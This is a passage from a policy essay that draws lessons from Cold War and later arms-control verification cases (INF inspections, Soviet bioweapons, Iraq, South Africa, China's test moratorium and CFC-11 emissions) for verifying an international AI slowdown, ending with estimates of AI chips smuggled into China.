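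The Kazakh stations added little proof that the halt was genuine, because they opened 11 months into it, watched one test site and ran only with Soviet permission. They were better evidence that the leadership would overrule its generals to let foreigners into a closed region. They also helped with a separate dispute over whether Moscow had been breaking a 1974 treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons.

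Reagan's government thought the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty limit on the size of underground nuclear tests. But American analysts were estimating the size of Soviet explosions partly from data on their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and carries seismic waves well, so Soviet tests looked bigger than they were. Random error made the estimates less reliable still. They put about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests above the limit, and the same methods put about the same number of American tests above it.

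Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on the subject in 1987, recalls that the agencies split three to three. The Joint Chiefs, the Defense Secretary's office and the arms control agency thought a violation was probable, while State, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan broke the tie by charging Moscow with a "likely" violation. In 1988 American experts measured an explosion at Semipalatinsk with a cable buried near the bomb, and in 1990 Reagan's successor withdrew the charge. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban had misrepresented the uncertainty in the seismic measurements to make a ban look impossible to verify.

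Access also let an accused state clear itself of a charge it could not have disproved while its borders were closed. Discussions of closed states usually focus on how they might cheat, so this episode is easy to overlook.

### From military exercises to missile bases

In September 1986 the Soviet Union agreed for the first time that foreign states had a right to send inspectors. The Stockholm Document, which 35 states adopted, covered military exercises in Europe as far east as the Urals. A state had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Any other signatory with doubts about a state's military activity could demand an inspection, which the host could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. Inspectors could enter within 36 hours of the request and stay for 48. Under this rule, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise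 near Minsk in August 1987.

They could see whether the troops matched the announcement, which helps if the worry is a surprise attack disguised as training. The document did not limit any weapons.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed that December, went much further and banned a whole class of missiles. Each government gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers and their locations. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Crews blew them up, burned them, crushed them or cut them in half while inspectors from the other side watched.

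Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, describes the rules in detail. There were five main kinds of inspection:

| Inspection | What inspectors checked | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Whether the declared sites held what the lists said | July and August 1988 |
| Elimination | The destruction of missiles and equipment | Up to 20 inspectors per team |
| Close-out | Whether a site had ended all work on the banned missiles | Within 60 days of the scheduled closure |
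| Short-notice | Declared missiles that remained, and later whether sites stayed closed | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five, then 10 for five |
| Portal monitoring | Shipments leaving one missile plant in each country | Up to 30 resident inspectors, for up to 13 years |

By the end of May 1991 the Americans had carried out more than 400 inspections and the Soviets 230. A short-notice team gave 16 hours' warning of its arrival and named the site only after landing. The host then had one hour to stop any missile from leaving the site and nine hours to get the team there. Inspectors recorded facts and could note ambiguities, but only their governments could judge whether there had been a violation.

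Inspectors could make these surprise visits only to sites on the lists and sites that had closed. With 20 visits a year and about 130 Soviet sites, each site would have had about a 15% chance of a visit in a given year if inspectors had chosen at random. Satellites could improve those odds by detecting suspicious activity. Only satellites and spies could check for undeclared bases.

The US compliance report of 1993 lists six small breaches found by the inspections, including two missiles that should already have left a base in Kazakhstan and some launchers parked briefly outside the agreed boundaries. Hafemeister attributes most of them to sloppiness and disputes over procedure. It is reassuring that inspectors noticed them, because a system that misses a couple of misplaced missiles might also miss a larger number of hidden ones.

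Even this treaty did not cover the warheads. Technicians removed them and the guidance parts before the missiles reached the destruction site, and neither side counted what the other kept.

### The gate at Votkinsk

The hardest case was a factory in Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals. The factory had assembled the SS-20, a banned missile with three warheads, and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile. The two missiles had similar first stages and were carried in similar canisters and railcars. The second stage was 2.87 meters long on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25. To enforce the ban, Americans had to be able to detect that 20-centimeter difference inside a sealed container.

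Under the INF Treaty, the United States stationed inspectors outside a Soviet missile plant. According to the US inspection agency's official history, *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, posted by the Federation of American Scientists, up to 30 inspectors watched the plant day and night and patrolled its perimeter. They could measure any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray the missile in its canister. They could also have a canister opened up to eight times a year. They had no right to enter the factory, so the Soviet Union kept its production methods secret. Soviet inspectors monitored a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, on similar terms, and at first took their measurements with a tape measure.

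The arrangement took a long time to work. The first Americans reached Votkinsk in July 1988, but the X-ray machine was still not in regular use by early 1990. That February, Soviet officials objected to the machine on grounds of radiation safety and to how the Americans stored the images. On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the two sides agreed to leave it in a guarded building while their governments argued. On March 9 plant officials took it away and sent out two more. None of the three was X-rayed, though the Americans had measured the cars by hand and looked inside one canister. Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze, experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant, and by the end of the month the machine was running.

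The objections may have been sincere or an excuse to delay. Either way, the signed treaty was not enough to get the Americans their X-rays. They got them because a committee existed to settle such disputes and both governments wanted the treaty to survive.

### The missiles nobody had declared

While the two sides argued over railcars, a worse problem emerged in East Germany. In March 1990 an American military team driving through the country photographed what it believed to be a battalion of SS-23s with East German markings, according to the Roanoke Times' *Soviet-Made Rockets May Violate Pact* (1990). The SS-23 was banned, and Moscow had said the previous October that it had finished destroying its own. East German officials then said publicly that they were getting rid of theirs. When Washington asked, Moscow confirmed that it had also sent some to Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria.

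The Soviet Union had declared and destroyed 239 SS-23 missiles, but its list had left out another 72, almost a quarter of the known total.

Moscow argued that it had handed the missiles over before signing the treaty, and that the three countries were not parties to it. The US government concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably also violated the rules on destroying the missiles' re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads. Hafemeister notes that American negotiators had not asked about missiles held by allies, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles that West Germany owned. Bulgaria and Slovakia still had SS-23s in 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997).

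The 72 missiles posed little military threat by 1990, but they seriously weaken the treaty as proof that inspection works. Hundreds of inspections at declared Soviet sites would have found the same things whether or not the East German army had its own missile battalion. In *The SS-23 Issue*, Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, argued that Washington would have stayed "totally in the dark" if Eastern Europe had not become freer. Hyde opposed relying on such treaties and was quick to see deception, but the record supports him on this point, because Moscow had not volunteered the information even while American inspectors were visiting its bases.

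### Which came first, inspection or political change?

Every big step toward inspection came after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. For decades before that, Soviet leaders had refused to let foreigners inspect their most sensitive military sites. American verification methods had not suddenly improved in 1985, so the new leadership is the likelier explanation.

One of Hoffman's cases shows how much checking depended on politics. The Pentagon claimed in 1985 that the Soviets had ground-based lasers at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, that could attack satellites. Velikhov knew the claim was wrong and proposed in February 1987 that Americans come and see. Central Committee staff objected that visitors would realize how old the equipment was, and the leadership turned him down within a week. When Americans visited in July 1989, Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist in the group, called the lasers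 "a relic". The earlier refusal had made it look as if the Soviets were hiding a secret weapon, which they did not have.

Inspections did have effects of their own. American officers watched Soviet crews blow up SS-20 missiles, so skeptical senators did not have to rely on Gorbachev's word that they were destroyed. Richter thinks the first round of missile inspections could have wrecked the treaty if the declared numbers had been wrong, but instead improved each side's view of the other's intentions. Negotiators then built similar inspections into the START treaty on long-range weapons.

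It seems most likely that political change in Moscow let the inspectors in, and that their reports then gave Washington reason to believe that part of that change was real. The reports did not justify trusting Moscow generally, because it was running a secret biological weapons program in the same years, and missile inspectors had no right to look for it.

Moscow agreed to intrusive inspection under a leader who already wanted to reduce secrecy and military spending, so this history gives little reason to hope that a well-designed inspection scheme would persuade Beijing to open up. The agreements verified by satellite are a more encouraging precedent, because Brezhnev accepted them without opening his country at all.

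The missile treaty's successful inspections from 1988 to 1991 are poor evidence of how well inspections work against a determined cheat, because a government that admits inspectors has usually decided not to cheat on a large scale at the places they will visit. Inspections ended in 2001, years before Washington accused Russia of the violation that led the United States to leave the treaty. Nobody can know whether continuing them would have prevented that violation, especially since the short-notice visits had never covered missile factories.

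### From missiles to chips and models

Chips can be counted roughly as launchers were, but the count has the same weakness. A fixed number of chips can do more as training becomes more efficient, just as a fixed number of silos became more powerful with each added warhead. An AI agreement modeled on the 1972 one would need regular cuts in its limits, or the parties would soon be verifying a chip count that no longer indicated AI capability.

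The gate at Votkinsk is a promising model for chip factories. Inspectors could count finished chips as they left without seeing how the factory made them. It is a poorer model for data centers. American officers could rely on 20 centimeters of metal to tell a banned missile from a permitted one, but inspectors have no equally dependable way yet to tell forbidden training from permitted use on the same chips. A ban is also simpler to check than a limit. After 1991 a single SS-20 anywhere was a violation, whereas a slowdown would leave many thousands of chips legally in use.

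A trained model is even harder to check because it is a file that someone can copy onto a few drives. Inspectors who watched a lab erase it could not tell whether another copy existed. Nobody could disguise a missile base with an hour's warning of an inspection, but an AI operator could switch its computers from training to serving customers in a few minutes.

The test halt is a good political precedent for an AI slowdown but a poor technical one. Nuclear tests shook the ground in Norway, so outsiders could detect them even when the Soviet government released nothing. A training run causes no such tremor. Its drain on the power grid may be visible, but so is that of every other large data center, so power use alone would not identify a training run.

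*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) draws on a database of 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties used their own inspectors 95% of the time. All ten clauses against interfering with national technical means also came from two-country treaties. On that record, a pact between Washington and Beijing would probably use American and Chinese inspectors and could copy the 1972 promises almost word for word. The paper also warns that inspection rules would need constant revision because AI changes every 6 to 24 months, and that a cluster of chips can train medical models as well as cyberweapons.

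The SS-23s suggest that American negotiators should ask early what China's partners and companies hold abroad. Chinese customers already rent computing power in other countries, which a register of chips inside China would leave out. Beijing would want the same information about chips in countries allied with the United States, and Washington should expect to give it, since avoiding the subject of West Germany's Pershings hurt Washington before.

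The missile treaty was also harder to reverse than a pause would be, because the missiles were destroyed. If Moscow had changed its mind in 1992, it would have had to build new SS-20s, and Americans were watching the gate of the factory that had assembled them. A lab that has only stopped training still has its chips, staff and latest model, and could resume the same day.

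## How other promises by closed states turned out

A rival judging a pause can mistakenly believe a false promise or disbelieve a true one. In the first version of the game, believing a sham pause was the more damaging mistake. The missile treaties made both mistakes less likely by giving each side something to count. Governments have also had to judge promises about biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and weapons that no longer existed, where counting was often harder.

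### The Soviet germ weapons program

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972, and the treaty took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspected a violation could only ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

Moscow expanded its biological weapons program instead of ending it. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes five military facilities and a complex of nearly 50 institutes and factories. The complex worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization. Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad that officially developed vaccines and ways to protect crops. According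 to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), its real purpose was to develop equipment and production methods for weapons, and by 1987 the Soviets could make 200 kg of plague a week. The cover was effective because a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and satellite images can't show which it is doing.

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions publicly in March 1980, but people do catch anthrax from meat, and when Soviet doctors presented their evidence in the United States in 1988, some American scientists found it plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, later led a team to the city. His team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims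 had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. By then Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted that the military was responsible.

Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet bioweapons scientist, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed a program ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Washington had formally accused Moscow of violating the Biological Weapons Convention since 1984, but the size of the program stayed hidden for more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. American and British experts visited in January 1991 but could not settle whether the program was offensive, because their hosts restricted what they could see and insisted that the work was defensive. Moscow did not admit to the program until 1992.

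Believing the Soviet promise to give up biological weapons probably did the United States less harm than believing a sham AI pause might, because American restraint did not depend on the Soviets keeping their word. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, because he thought nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent.

Soviet scientists did not believe Nixon. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were just hiding their program better. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. The American promise was true, but a free press and an independent Congress had not been enough to convince him of it.

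### Why nobody believed Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles, and to give them up under international supervision. Sanctions would stay in place until it did. Iraq hid much of what it had. That summer, with inspectors already in the country, it secretly destroyed many of the hidden weapons and kept few records, so it lost the best evidence that it had disarmed.

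Iraq admitted the secret destruction in March 1992, but it denied having made biological weapons until 1995. It handed over a large archive only after Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, defected in August of that year. Some gaps in Iraq's accounting were never resolved. In January 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, reported that an Iraqi air force document implied Iraq might still have 6,500 chemical bombs it had not accounted for. Iraq no longer had these bombs, but it could not easily prove that.

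*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how Iraq's leaders made an end to sanctions unlikely whether they revealed more or continued their denials. Each truthful admission proved that the previous declaration had been false, so inspectors had good reason to ask what else was missing. The United States further reduced the reward for honesty in 1997, when Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that the UN should lift sanctions once Iraq met its obligations on weapons.

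Braut-Hegghammer argues that this was worse because Iraq's leaders could not be sure their subordinates were following orders. In an Oxford talk based on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer described disputes within the state over what to disclose and what to deny. Officials' years of concealment also left evidence that looked like a continuing program. One scientist, Mahdi Obeidi, buried parts and drawings for uranium centrifuges in his Baghdad garden, where they stayed until 2003.

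Even attempts to comply could look like cheating. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell played the Security Council an intercepted conversation in which an Iraqi officer ordered another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. American analysts took it as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. But Woods, Lacey and Murray, who studied captured Iraqi documents, concluded in *Saddam's Delusions* (2006) that the regime had been trying to clear away leftovers of old programs before inspectors could find and misinterpret them.

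Fear of looking weak may also have played a part. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. He could not fully convince Washington that he had no chemical weapons if he wanted Iran to think he might. This explains the years without inspectors, from 1998 to 2002, better than the final months, because by December 2002 Iraq had let inspectors return and formally declared that it had no such weapons.

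UN teams carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq in under four months and found no sign of revived weapons programs. This could leave a suspicious government unconvinced. For example, a hypothetical government that was 90% sure Iraq had hidden weapons, and thought inspectors had an 80% chance of finding them, would still be 64% sure after a clean report.

The United States invaded Iraq on March 20, 2003, and it soon became clear that Iraq had no such weapons (Helfont, 2023, *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*). A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that Washington mainly wanted to stop a suspected nuclear program that it expected to shift the balance of power quickly and heavily toward Iraq. Many American officials fear the same kind of shift from Chinese AI. A government with that fear may act even if it sees only a fairly small chance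 that the other side is lying.

Perhaps no proof would have been enough. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into those who think the war was mainly about the threat from weapons and terrorism and those who think it was mainly about preserving American dominance. If the second group is right, the Iraq case is partly about American goals, and better inspections would not have prevented the war.

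### What South Africa gave its inspectors

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them, finishing in 1991. That July it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons, and it declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It did not disclose the bombs until March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament. South Africa was less closed than the Soviet Union or Iraq, since it had working courts and some opposition newspapers, but neither the courts nor the newspapers had exposed the program.

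Like Saddam Hussein's government, de Klerk's had hidden its weapons, taken them apart with no foreigners watching and destroyed the blueprints. But it then invited inspectors to go anywhere they reasonably wanted. The inspectors interviewed people who had worked on the program, examined parts of the dismantled bombs and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable.

Most importantly, South Africa gave International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors years of daily operating records from the plant that had enriched its uranium. The inspectors could calculate how much bomb-grade uranium the plant should have produced and compare the result with the stock they measured. The figures did not quite match at first, but after more work the agency concluded that the difference was within the uncertainty of the calculation and that it had no reason to think the declaration incomplete.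 Governments accepted this conclusion, although it did not prove that no uranium was missing.

Enriched uranium was a bottleneck for South Africa, which could not build a bomb without it and had only one plant that made enough for weapons. Iraq's chemical bombs had no comparable bottleneck. AI chips do, because only a few companies make them. If China handed over a register of its chips, inspectors could compare it with those companies' sales records, though smuggling and China's own production would leave a much larger margin of error than inspectors faced with South Africa's uranium.

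South Africa also had little reason to want others to think it was still armed, and showing that it had no bombs did it no harm. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat had faded and the government wanted to end its isolation.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

China's own promises are more direct evidence, though none closely resembles a pause. On September 25, 2015, Xi and President Obama pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and was threatening sanctions before Xi's visit.

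The security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that the number of networks broken into each month by the Chinese groups it tracked fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, and much of it came before the pledge. FireEye thought that exposure, American pressure and Xi's reorganization of the armed forces had all contributed. It could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the decline may have been a move to fewer but better-hidden attacks.

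In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long campaign of commercial theft. The American and British governments said China had broken its promise not to steal secrets to help its companies, but China denied it. Investigators can often trace an intrusion to a group, but whether the theft broke the promise depended on why the group took the files. A state can say it stole an aircraft design for its air force, and there may be no way to show that it meant to help a manufacturer.

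Some accusations of Chinese hacking are not evidence of whether China kept its 2015 pledge. In October 2026, American officials said they had seized seven internet domains linked to Chinese hackers, a claim a reporter raised at *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 9, 2026*. The hackers had allegedly targeted critical infrastructure, which the pledge did not cover.

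The pledge is a warning against AI limits that depend on the purpose of the work, such as a rule allowing a type of training only for safety research. It is also modestly encouraging, because the threat of sanctions seems to have changed Chinese behavior for a while.

### The gas that blew across the sea

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required China to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes after 2012. Somebody was probably making the gas again, most likely in eastern Asia.

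*Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (2019), by Rigby and colleagues, then traced much of the global rise to eastern China. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma recorded spikes of CFC-11 above the normal background when the wind blew from China. The researchers used weather models to work out where that air had been, and estimated which emissions would best explain the spikes. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei and explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The stations received too little air from the rest of China to show much about emissions there.

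Nobody has shown that Beijing ordered or approved the illegal use of CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found foam companies in ten provinces that admitted using it. Chinese officials inspected roughly 1,200 companies that year and said they found only about ten offenders, which on its own would have made the problem look trivial.

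CFC-11 emissions from eastern China then fell quickly. Park and colleagues, in *A Decline in Emissions of CFC-11 and Related Chemicals from Eastern China* (2021), estimated 2019 emissions at 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes, which was 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year below the 2014–2017 level. They thought that public reporting, followed by action from Chinese industry and government, might explain the drop.

Foreign scientists therefore caught a violation without entering China, and Beijing apparently dealt with it. But they took about five years to notice it and another year to locate it. They could measure only the gas that escaped, while the treaty restricts production. Foam holds CFC-11 for decades, and Park and colleagues estimated that up to 112,000 extra tonnes might remain locked in products and buildings. The delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, but rivals could not tolerate a five-year head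 start in AI.

### The dispute over China's nuclear tests

China announced a halt to its nuclear tests in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) marked the 30th anniversary by praising the country's "restraint, reliability, and responsibility". Nobody has accused China of a large underground test in those 30 years, and such a test would have been very hard to hide.

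The dispute is about small nuclear tests. In a speech on February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that China had carried out "nuclear explosive tests", including one on June 22, 2020, and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. The American delegation in Geneva circulated the speech as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. China had allegedly muffled the blasts in underground cavities, a method that had worried American seismologists in the 1980s.

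The organization that monitors the test ban reported that day that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion. But its network could detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). On February 17, Floyd added that the network had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart, which were far too weak to identify with confidence from those data alone.

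China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the first statement as proof that the accusation was "completely groundless", according to *Ambassador Li Song Firmly Refutes U.S. Accusation* (2026), which the Foreign Ministry published. The statement does not prove this, because the network cannot reliably identify explosions below 500 tons and would probably have missed a test of the kind DiNanno described.

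*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an assessment by the German research institute SWP, explains how the American figures are related. The State Department puts the apparent yield at 10 tons. A cavity might weaken the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, so the true yield could have been 200 to 400 tons, too large for the experiments the treaty allows. SWP also thinks the second signal could have been the cavity collapsing. It calls the evidence inconclusive but says governments should take the accusation seriously.

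The locations fit this account poorly. Floyd's two positions are about 60 km apart, but a blast and the collapse of its cavity would happen in the same place. SWP puts the source beneath China's test site at Lop Nur. However, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese institute JIIA, notes that the reported coordinates are more than 100 km from the site and that nobody has announced finding radioactive traces. The mismatch may just reflect how hard it is to locate such faint events.

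Independent checks have not settled the U.S. charge that China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal that could be consistent with an explosion. But earthquakes can produce similar patterns, especially when only one good station records them, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of one tunnel area from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change. However, the site is large, and a test deep in a tunnel might leave no trace visible in satellite images.

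Both governments have motives that make their claims weaker evidence. China has carried out only 45 known tests, against 1,054 by the United States, so it would learn more from another test than the United States would. The United States may want a reason to resume testing, as Beijing alleges. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the country would test "on an equal basis" with others, and SWP says the accusations might give Washington a legal justification. American officials may have better evidence that they can't publish, but other governments have reason to want to see it after American claims about Iraq's weapons proved wrong.

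China has done little to clear itself. According to SWP, China declined an American invitation to visit the test site in Nevada. PISM (2026), a Polish institute, notes that the State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking the monitoring organization's access to seismic sensors. The treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. Even then, a single inspection could cover an area no more than 50 km across, which is too small to include both of Floyd's positions. The short-lived radioactive gases from a 2020 explosion would also have decayed long ago.

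The two governments may have begun looking for a solution. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they had been talking quietly about China's arsenal. In October, CNN reported that China had proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, starting with discussion of American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported that the United States was also willing to discuss visits to test sites. Three days later, China's Foreign Ministry said the report was "not true". If China did make the offer, it was willing to consider such visits but not to admit this publicly.

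The moratorium is thus good evidence that China will keep a promise when breaking it would be easy to detect, but poor evidence of what it does when a violation would be hard to detect. Better instruments could make small nuclear tests easier to detect. On September 30, 2026, the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of such tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

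### Measurement, access and motive

| Promise | What outsiders could measure | What foreign inspectors could visit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ban on germ weapons | Very little | Nothing until 1991 | False, with its scale hidden for over 14 years |
| Iraqi disarmament | Buildings and equipment, but not weapons already destroyed | Most sites, with obstruction, in 1991–98 and 2002–03 | Largely true by the mid-1990s, but not believed |
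| South African disarmament | Uranium, using plant records | Almost anything they asked for | True and believed |
| Chinese pledge on commercial hacking | Intrusions that someone noticed | Nothing | Fewer intrusions at first, then accusations of theft |
| Chinese ban on CFC-11 | Emissions from eastern China | No treaty right to search factories | Companies broke the ban, then emissions fell |
| Chinese test moratorium | Explosions above about 500 tons | Nothing | No known large tests, small ones in dispute |

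Six cases can't show how often closed states cheat, because a state that hid its violation successfully would not be among them. They do suggest that the type of evidence mattered more than the type of government. Soviet leaders hid a huge germ weapons program inside vaccine plants at a time when they could not hide a radar in Siberia. Other countries could check whether China had carried out a large nuclear test much more easily than they could check why its hackers had taken a file.

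Access for inspectors mattered most when a state was telling the truth. Iraq and South Africa both let inspectors in, but only South Africa could show them where the essential material had gone. South Africa's leaders were also content for the world to know they were unarmed, while Saddam Hussein did not want neighboring Iran, an enemy, to know that Iraq was. China might be in Iraq's position if it paused AI development while short of chips and preferred to keep Washington unsure about the shortage.

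Some parts of an AI pause would be harder to hide than others. A very large data center, like a large nuclear test, is difficult to hide. Work on better training methods needs little equipment and looks like ordinary research, much as germ weapons work looked like medicine. Rivals who saw a state comply on large data centers would therefore still know little about whether it had paused the research.

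Iraq's experience also suggests that an agreement should leave room to correct a false first declaration. China's government may not know where all the chips smuggled into the country are, and it would have reasons to leave some off its first declaration. If the United States treated every later correction as proof of bad faith, China would have the same reason as Iraq to keep quiet. A grace period in which both countries could add missing chips without penalty would make honest corrections less risky. It would have to be short, or a cheating state could wait and admit only the chips that inspectors were about to find.

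## Could a hidden AI project be detected from outside?

A grace period for missing chips is safe only if few are missing, or if other countries would notice a secret project that used them. Before inspectors arrive, a rival has to judge this from outside. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024) list five methods that need little or no help from the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records. They consider none foolproof alone and recommend combining them.

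### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips, which may be easier than hunting for secret data centers. More than 80% of data centers' electricity at the time went to work other than AI, so a search for them would turn up mostly irrelevant buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips. A government that knew how many chips had entered China, and where nearly all of them were, would not have to find every secret building, because few chips would be left to put in them.

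AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments could already detect a hidden AI project by making the leading chip companies hand over their production and sales records and comparing the totals with the chips at declared sites. Governments would also use satellite images and electricity data as an extra precaution. This should work well for chips that Nvidia sells directly to a large American cloud company. But a seller's records may show only the first buyer, and some buyers have allegedly sent their chips on to China.

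In 2024 the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and The Information each described widespread smuggling of banned chips into China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts. The Financial Times later reported that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into the country between April and July 2025.

Epoch AI has also made the most careful public estimate of the total smuggled into China through 2025, which it puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, whichever chips supply it.) To reach this figure, Epoch first looked at the supply side, adding up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted or went missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting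 $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Epoch also looked at the Chinese side, multiplying the number of gray-market dealers by the volume each one probably handles.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch allows for anything from 10% to 80%, with a middle value of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The 300,000 alleged chips would imply a total of 375,000 if 80% had come to light, or 3 million if only 10% had. Epoch's final range is narrower because Epoch discounts allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and because the gray-market figures provide a second check.

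The newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch borrowed part of its method.

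Some of the best clues come from China's own records. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) uses contracts from Chinese universities to show where restricted chips end up, including one for a facial recognition server at Minzu University of China. But a government planning a secret project could stop both kinds of record from being published.

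Epoch's figures imply that China had also legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.9 million, with a range of 1.5 million to 2.8 million from uncertainty about smuggling alone. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat public figures on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems. The US government may know more, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only a "hope" that it secretly keeps a credible estimate.

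Another problem is that China makes its own AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, in line with the figure Anthropic cites, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts the share at 4%, even though it assumes that Huawei makes two million chips.

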